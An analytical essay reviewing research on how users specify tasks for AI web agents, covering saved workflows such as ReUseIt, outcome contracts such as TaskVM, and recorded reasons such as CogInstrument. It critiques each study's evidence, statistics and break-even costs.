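Software can extract a workflow from past work, so that a person doesn't have to write one. *Agent Workflow Memory*, a 2024 system, found routines that recurred in an agent's earlier runs and added them to the agent's memory for later tasks. It improved success on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, by 24.6%.

Reading an extracted workflow is a poor way to check it. In *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) had an LLM extract procedures from customer-service conversations. Annotators then checked ten of these workflows for each step in the company's actual procedures, but agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Choubey and colleagues therefore had an agent follow each workflow with simulated customers and checked whether the customers got the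 right outcome. An LLM's judgments of the outcomes closely matched people's (0.92). A user could similarly test a saved workflow by running it on a trip whose best options they already know.

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) extracted workflows from both failed and successful runs. This is a different team from the one that tested skills in realistic settings. Before building the system, they asked six people to watch recordings of failed web tasks and correct the agent's plan. Many of the mistakes were small but enough to make the task fail. On one travel site, for example, the agent tried to add adults by clicking the plus sign next to "Children". People's corrections raised average success only from 68.1% to 73.5%, and one participant said they could have done the task themselves in the time it took to write the instructions.

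ReUseIt tries to find and fix these mistakes before the user sees them. It builds a workflow in five steps:

1. An LLM creates up to three variants of the task. For a flight search, one variant might change the cities, another might switch from one-way to round-trip, and another might use a different website.
2. The agent attempts the original task and each variant five times, for a total of about 20 runs.
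3. An LLM reads the failed runs and turns the failures into condition checks. For example, "After setting the number of adults, make sure the page shows the requested number."
4. It then looks at how successful runs got past the same point and writes a fallback action, such as "Try again using the plus sign next to 'Adults'."
5. It inserts the checks and fallbacks into a plan based on the successful runs, leaving out particular cities and dates so that the workflow suits other trips.

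When the agent later uses the workflow, an LLM checks a screenshot before or after each checked step to determine whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times, using the fallback action. If the retries fail, ReUseIt shows the user where the agent got stuck and suggests what to do. ReUseIt then adds the user's answer to the workflow as a new check or fallback.

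Practising a flight search takes about 53 minutes if the runs are done one after another, and less if they are done in parallel. The user doesn't have to watch, but the system learns how websites work, not what the user wants. If the user wants a direct flight but the request doesn't say so, a run that finds a connecting flight counts as a success and never produces a check that would catch the mistake.

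### How much the workflow helped

Liu and colleagues tested ReUseIt on 15 types of web tasks, such as finding concerts in New York or the cheapest spa deals. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| What the agent had | Average success |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% |
| The task and a log of a successful run | 41.4% |
| The task and a plan | 48.6% |
| The task and a ReUseIt workflow without fallbacks | 50.1% |
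| The task and a full ReUseIt workflow | 70.1% |

The workflow's advice on how to recover from a failed step seems to account for most of the improvement, rather than the extra attempts it gives the agent. The version without fallbacks also allowed three retries per failed step, but it was only 1.5 points better than the plan. Without recovery advice, agents tended to repeat the same mistake. Adding fallbacks improved results by another 20 points without allowing more retries.

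The evidence on new tasks is weaker. The paper's introduction describes the variants as "unseen", but according to its description of the experiment, the agent ran each task and its variants, and ReUseIt then built a workflow from those runs. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of variants for testing. The workflow therefore appears to have been built from runs on the same searches and websites used in the test. The plan and the log came from successful runs, so those two conditions lacked information from failures on the variants.

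The 70.1% is good evidence that a workflow helps an agent repeat tasks it has practised, which is useful to someone who runs the same search every week. It is much weaker evidence that a workflow helps on a website the agent has never visited. ALLOY's participants adapted their workflows to new tasks, but those tasks had no prompt condition for comparison. A better test would be to build the workflow from some websites and try it on others.

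### Can the automatic judge be trusted?

GPT-4o judged whether each run had succeeded from the agent's answer and last three screenshots. A person rechecked 45 of these judgments and disagreed with 10 (kappa 0.53). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that GPT-4o passed 4 of the 16 failed runs and rejected 6 of the 29 successful ones.

Such errors would usually make the conditions look more alike. With those error rates, an agent that always failed would score 25%, and one that always succeeded would score 79%. The true gap would then be larger than the measured gap between 24.2% and 70.1%. This assumes the judge was equally accurate in every condition, and 45 decisions are too few to check that. For example, if the workflow led agents to write more convincing answers to failed tasks, the judge might have passed more of them by mistake. The order of the results is probably right,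 but the exact figures are uncertain.

### Nine people and their corrections

To see whether the workflows saved people effort, Liu and colleagues showed recordings of web agents to nine employees of a large company, four of whom had also taken part in the earlier study. Each person watched six runs from two types of task. The agent had only the task in two runs, the task and a plan in two, and a ReUseIt workflow in the other two. Participants explained what had gone wrong and could offer guidance.

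Participants gave 9 pieces of guidance for the ReUseIt runs and 17 each for the runs with a plan and the runs with the task alone. The pieces averaged about 43 words for both ReUseIt and the plan, and 56 for the task alone. Participants found ReUseIt's explanations of failures the most helpful, and some said the condition checks showed them where to look for problems.

This suggests that people had less to correct, but not that each correction was easier. An agent that fails less often needs less guidance. Participants watched recordings, so they didn't have to notice a problem while doing something else, decide whether to interrupt, or wait to see if their advice worked. The study also didn't use NASA-TLX or another standard measure of workload.

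Liu and colleagues then added the participants' guidance to the workflows and ran them again. Average success was 86.5% across all six types of task before the edits, and 87.0% afterward across the four types that participants chose to edit. Participants had left the product and publication searches alone because they were satisfied with them. Because the two averages cover different sets of tasks, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the guidance.

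The edits raised success from 67.5% to 76.7% on flight searches, which had the most room for improvement, from 86.7% to 90.0% on housing searches, and from 86.7% to 88.9% on pet adoption. The published averages imply a gain of between about 2 and 7 points across the four edited tasks. With so few runs, that gain could be due to chance, but the comparison of 86.5% with 87.0% understates what people added. The success rate also measures only whether the agent completed the stated task, so guidance that made a result suit someone's personal taste wouldn't have raised it.

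### When a saved workflow pays off

How soon a workflow saves more time than it took to write also depends on how many failures it prevents. As an illustration with invented times, suppose a workflow takes 15 minutes to write, starting a run with it takes 1 minute, writing a new prompt instead takes 3 minutes, and each failure takes the user 5 minutes to deal with. The 5-minute figure is plausible, since people in ReUseIt's first study took about 5 minutes per recording to find what had gone wrong and about another 5 to write guidance.

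If ReUseIt's failure rates apply, the average cost per run is:

$$\text{Prompt: } 3 + 0.758 \times 5 = 6.8 \text{ minutes}$$

$$\text{Workflow: } 1 + 0.299 \times 5 = 2.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The workflow saves 4.3 minutes per run, so it recovers the 15 minutes during the fourth. After three runs, the user has spent 22.5 minutes with the workflow and 20.4 with prompts. After four, the totals are 25.0 and 27.2. In general, the workflow pays off once the number of runs $N$ satisfies:

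$$N > \frac{A}{(s_p - s_w) + c\,(f_p - f_w)}$$

Here $A$ is the time it takes to write the workflow, $s_p$ and $s_w$ are the times to start a run with a prompt and with the workflow, $c$ is the time lost to a failure, and $f_p$ and $f_w$ are the failure rates with each.

A stronger model delays the break-even point because a prompt alone fails less often, so the workflow has fewer failures to prevent. The comparison also changes if the user saves the prompt and edits only the city and dates. The last column of the table assumes that this takes 1 minute, the same as starting the workflow. All the failure rates except ReUseIt's are invented.

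| Failures with a prompt | Failures with a workflow | Pays off against a new prompt each time | Pays off against a saved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.8% (ReUseIt) | 29.9% (ReUseIt) | From the 4th run | From the 7th run |
| 30% | 15% | From the 6th run | From the 21st run |
| 10% | 5% | From the 7th run | From the 61st run |
| 10% | 10% | From the 8th run | Never |

With a strong model, most of the saving comes from not having to write the request again, and a saved prompt has the same benefit. Few people will plan 61 similar weekends away, but an analyst might collect the same data every morning.

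The time it takes to fix a failure can matter more than the failure rate. If a wrong booking takes an hour to sort out, a workflow that lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5% makes up for the time spent creating it by the third run, compared with writing a new prompt each time, or by the fifth, compared with reusing a saved prompt. Forgotten preferences also count as failures. If the Chicago user sometimes forgets to type "direct flights only", saving the instruction in a workflow or a prompt would prevent that mistake.

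## Specifying outcomes or reasons instead of steps

The workflows described so far all consist of steps. An agent can complete every step without error and still miss the goal or change something the user wanted left alone. In one test scenario in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a user asks a web agent for the date of their last flu shot, and the agent proposes an action that would also give broad consent for the use of their health data. The user would not have learned about the consent from a plan with the step "look up the flu shot".

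One response is to let users specify the result and leave the steps to the agent. Programmers call a list of actions imperative and a description of the desired result declarative. *From Imperative to Declarative* (2025) applies this distinction to the software that agents operate. For example, the model specifies that a scrollbar should be at 50% and the interface moves it there, so the model doesn't have to drag the scrollbar and check where it landed.

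### Postponing a briefing by a day

*Task-State Governance* extends the idea to users with an October 2026 prototype called TaskVM. Its main example is a project briefing that must move back a day. The calendar entry and team announcement must change, but an already booked flight must stay as it is. A colleague may also ask for a different date while the agent is working. Editing a plan changes what the agent will try next, but it doesn't show which changes have already taken effect, which records are off limits or which actions the user can no longer undo.

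In TaskVM, the user edits facts about the applications. With invented days, this is how the task might look halfway through:

| Fact | What the user wants | What the application shows |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the briefing in the calendar | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Date in the team announcement | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Date of the flight | Must stay Thursday | Thursday |

The task isn't finished, because the announcement still has the old date. *Task-State Governance* calls this arrangement a contract and defines success like this:

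$$\text{Valid}(\mathcal{T}) \iff (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the task, each $S$ is a set of facts, $\models$ means "satisfies" and $\land$ means "and". The task has succeeded only if a new check of the applications shows that every change the user asked for was made and every protected fact is intact, so an agent that moves the briefing but cancels the flight has failed.

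A separate verifier, which can't see the agent's reasoning, checks new screenshots and doesn't count the agent's own report as evidence. It also looks for signs that the agent made the change, so that the agent doesn't get credit for something that was already true. In the tests, however, the agent and the verifier ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could make the same mistake. Screenshots can also be misleading, because a booking page may show a new date before the airline has processed the change.

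A bigger problem is that a list of protected facts, like a prompt, contains only what the user thought to mention. Someone who protects the flight may forget to protect the meeting room. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that a checklist written before a task often can't anticipate side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and recommends a separate review of everything the agent did.

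TaskVM also sorts actions by whether the agent can take them back:

- **Reversible** actions leave no trace once the agent undoes them. An example is ticking a box on a form that the agent hasn't submitted.
- **Compensatable** actions have lasting effects that another action can counteract. The agent can follow a mistaken notification with a correction, though people may already have read the first message.
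- **Irreversible** actions include completing a payment and deleting an account's archives.

When a user asks to roll back, TaskVM previews what it can restore and marks what it can't. Classifying an action as compensatable or irreversible depends on judgement. For example, a mistaken notification is compensatable under the paper's definition, but one user study task treats a sent message as irreversible.

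### Slightly more successes in twice the time

The researchers tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated office, social media and content applications. They compared it with two agents running on the same model, one that acted directly from screenshots and one that wrote a plan first. A task counted as a success only if the agent met every condition that applied, such as leaving protected fields alone and stopping when told to.

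| | TaskVM | Agent acting directly | Agent planning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Model calls per task | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

TaskVM succeeded on six tasks that the direct agent failed, and failed three on which the direct agent succeeded. A split at least that uneven would happen about half the time by chance. The planning agent also failed those six tasks, which involved sequences of changes, screens that changed partway through and a rollback. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 rollback trials. The other agents never did, but they had no rollback command.

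All three agents failed every task in the "cross-app" category. This is a weakness for TaskVM, whose main example needs changes in both a calendar and an announcement. The researchers also derived the tasks from TaskVM's own design, so the benchmark probably favours it. They didn't test an ordinary agent with a separate verifier, so any benefit could come from the extra checking rather than the contract.

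### What replaying the agent's work can show

In the user study, 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and a chat window, and about half started with each. The tasks were small, such as liking a particular social media post or changing a reply to a calendar invitation. Partway through, the experimenter changed the goal or something changed in the application, and the participant had to step in.

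For each task, both interfaces played back the same recording instead of controlling a live agent. The software matched the participant's instructions to one of several prepared continuations. If none matched, an operator steered the participant back to the script.

| Rating | TaskVM | Chat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recovering from mistakes (out of 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | 0.005 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.003 |
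| Overall workload (out of 100, lower is better) | 29.8 | 39.1 | 0.094 |
| Mental demand (out of 100, lower is better) | 41.5 | 49.7 | 0.25 |
| Physical demand (out of 100, lower is better) | 18.0 | 31.0 | 0.009 |

The differences in control and trust are fairly well supported, since both would remain significant after correcting for the study's six overall scales, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The difference in workload isn't significant, and a study would need about 63 people to reliably detect an effect of this size. Only physical demand differed significantly among the six NASA-TLX scales, so there is little evidence that TaskVM reduces mental effort.

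Because the agent's runs were replayed, it made the same errors at the same points in both conditions. The higher ratings for TaskVM must therefore come from the interface or from what people expected of it. With a live agent, TaskVM users might have rated the interface higher because they happened to see more flawless runs.

For the same reason, the study can't show that people get better results with TaskVM. A badly written contract couldn't make the agent do the wrong thing, and participants couldn't find out how often real rollbacks fail. It also can't show how they would react to the wait with a live agent. In the benchmark, TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent.

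Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with chat. The 26 who didn't use it with TaskVM may still have felt more in control because they could see the button. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, participants said the plan editor gave them a sense of control, although they almost never used its features.

Participants made the right correction themselves equally often with TaskVM and chat (18 of 35 scored attempts each), and the recordings didn't determine this outcome. But 18 people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. About nine people would have succeeded with both if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, and more if some people were simply better at correcting agents. The pattern looks more like a product of how the researchers assigned or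 scored the tasks than of individual behaviour, which is their explanation. The equal totals are therefore weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good for making corrections.

The study also compared TaskVM with chat rather than with an editable plan like Cocoa's, so it can't show whether people are better off editing outcomes or steps, the question *Task-State Governance* raises.

### Fourteen people with their own tasks

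Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a live agent and tasks they chose themselves, such as sending messages and finding videos. They reported an average workload of 15.5 out of 100, compared with the 25.2 they had reported for TaskVM and 49.9 for chat in the main study.

This time they had picked the tasks, had practised, and had no chat interface for comparison. They were also the people TaskVM had suited best in the main study, where their workload was 24.7 points lower with it than with chat. The 23 people who didn't return had reported almost identical workloads with both, so the 9-point average difference in that study came entirely from these 14 people.

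Nobody measured how many of the tasks succeeded. One participant asked the agent partway through a task to find out whether a colleague could work overtime, and the agent finished the original task and then asked. Four people described problems with the agent itself, such as repeating the same action in a loop. Two wanted TaskVM to set checkpoints automatically wherever something was likely to go wrong, so they wouldn't have to predict the agent's mistakes.

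### Recording why the user wants something

An agent sometimes needs to know the reason behind a request, as well as the step or outcome the user specified. For example, if a user is travelling to a small coastal town with no direct flights, the agent can't carry out the step "choose the cheapest direct flight" or achieve the outcome "a direct flight". It needs to know why the user prefers direct flights to judge whether a long layover is acceptable.

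*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that lets users edit such reasons. As the user chats, the assistant picks out facts, beliefs, preferences and constraints, and draws arrows between them. An arrow can mean that one item makes another possible, limits it or settles it. In the paper's example, a woman planning a family weekend mentions her husband's back pain. The assistant asks whether to keep the camping idea with a better mattress or switch to a cabin hotel. She chooses the hotel, and the assistant adds an arrow from the back pain to that choice. She can change or delete any item or arrow.

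The assistant can save a pattern of reasons, such as putting comfort first, and suggest it for a later task, where the user accepts, changes or rejects it. Unlike a saved workflow, the pattern doesn't include the earlier task's steps or answer, so it could apply to a very different task. The woman in the example later reuses hers to plan a team event at work.

Wang and colleagues had 12 experienced LLM users try both CogInstrument and an ordinary chat assistant, both running GPT-5.3. Each person used one tool to plan a trip to Hong Kong and then a trip to Paris, and used the other to design a fitness plan and then a study plan. Midway through each task, the researcher added conflicting constraints, such as a smaller budget.

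Participants rated CogInstrument higher than chat for carrying their reasoning over to the second task (5.29 versus 3.62 out of 7; p = 0.014). But the chat assistant had no way to do this, because Wang and colleagues cleared the conversation between tasks in both conditions and only CogInstrument had another way to carry anything over. Outside the study, users could continue the same chat or paste in their old plan. Other questions also favoured CogInstrument. One was whether people could see how their ideas depended on each other, which CogInstrument's graph displays and a chat doesn't.

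In the logs, people reused the suggested patterns selectively, and often only after doing a good deal of work on the new task. This makes sense, because someone who knows little about the new task can't judge whether an old reason applies to it.

CogInstrument was more mentally demanding than chat (p = 0.041), while overall workload and usability didn't differ significantly. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra effort is productive because it helps people understand their own reasoning. Participants reported that the tool made them more aware of how they were thinking, and one called it "high-threshold, high-reward". But the study didn't measure the quality of the plans, so it's unknown whether the extra effort improved them.

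### When the method matters

TaskVM's condition for success does not include how the agent reached the result, which some preferences are about. A person researching visa rules may want the agent to consult official sources, even if a blog gives the same answer. A bank has to carry out its checks on a new customer even when the right decision seems obvious. A step can also stand in for a standard that the user can't put into words, such as what counts as a bad review.

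Some methods leave evidence in the result, so they can be treated as outcomes. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a guide for developers, describes a research brief that cites a press release instead of the original filing. A user could write a rule against this, and a separate model could check the citations. But a hotel recommendation looks the same whether or not the agent read any reviews, so someone has to check what the agent did. Even the TaskVM benchmark requires the agent to pass through certain checkpoints on the way to the result.

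OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* sensibly advises developers to describe the outcome, the criteria for success and the side effects the agent may cause, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". Older models needed more guidance to stay on track, but the same guidance can keep a newer model from finding a better route. OpenAI is giving advice about its own model, but the advice fits the finding in *SkillsBench* that elaborate written procedures sometimes made agents do worse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI likewise says developers often don't need to prescribe every step, but should still supply hard constraints and say when the model needs approval.

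Specifying an outcome works better for tasks like postponing a meeting, where the user can easily check the result and doesn't care which buttons the agent clicks. Specifying steps works better for compliance checks, or for research in which the choice of sources affects how far the user can trust the answer. Giving reasons is most useful in planning, where constraints are likely to conflict or change.

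### Combining outcomes, steps and reasons

A single request can contain all three. For the Chicago trip, it might look like this:

| Part of the request | Chicago trip |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Direct flights and two hotel nights for under $700 in total |
| What must stay | The lunch with a friend already in Saturday's calendar |
| Required step | Read recent guest reviews before choosing a hotel |
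| Reason | The user flies direct to avoid missing a connection |
| Approval | Ask before paying for anything |

The agent would work out the remaining steps itself. None of this needs a special interface. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has separate sections for the goal, success criteria, constraints (including limits on side effects) and conditions for stopping or asking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests letting the agent do all the reversible work before it asks for approval, so that the user approves something concrete. Here, the agent would fill in the booking forms and stop before paying.

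When the user specifies an outcome, software can check the result against it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature in which the user writes the criteria, a separate model grades the output against them, and the agent tries again if the output falls short. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in its own tests. The gain could come from the written criteria, the grading or the extra attempts.

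Another way to combine the forms is to attach an outcome to each step. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues that an explicit procedure makes it easier to find out why a plan failed, but that high-stakes systems should also check the environment for the intended results. The paper doesn't test this argument across different kinds of task. ReUseIt's condition checks work similarly.

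There is little evidence yet on whether combining steps and outcomes works better than using either alone. When the TaskVM researchers added written procedures, 4 of 21 tasks went from failure to success and 3 went from success to failure. *Waypoint* combines an editable plan with a checklist of conditions for the finished software. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out *Waypoint* plans unsupervised than plans from an ordinary plan mode (p = 0.035), but they didn't rate the *Waypoint* plans as significantly more correct, and none of the six NASA-TLX workload scales differed significantly. One developer usually skipped planning for small features, but would use *Waypoint* for "large features that touch many files".
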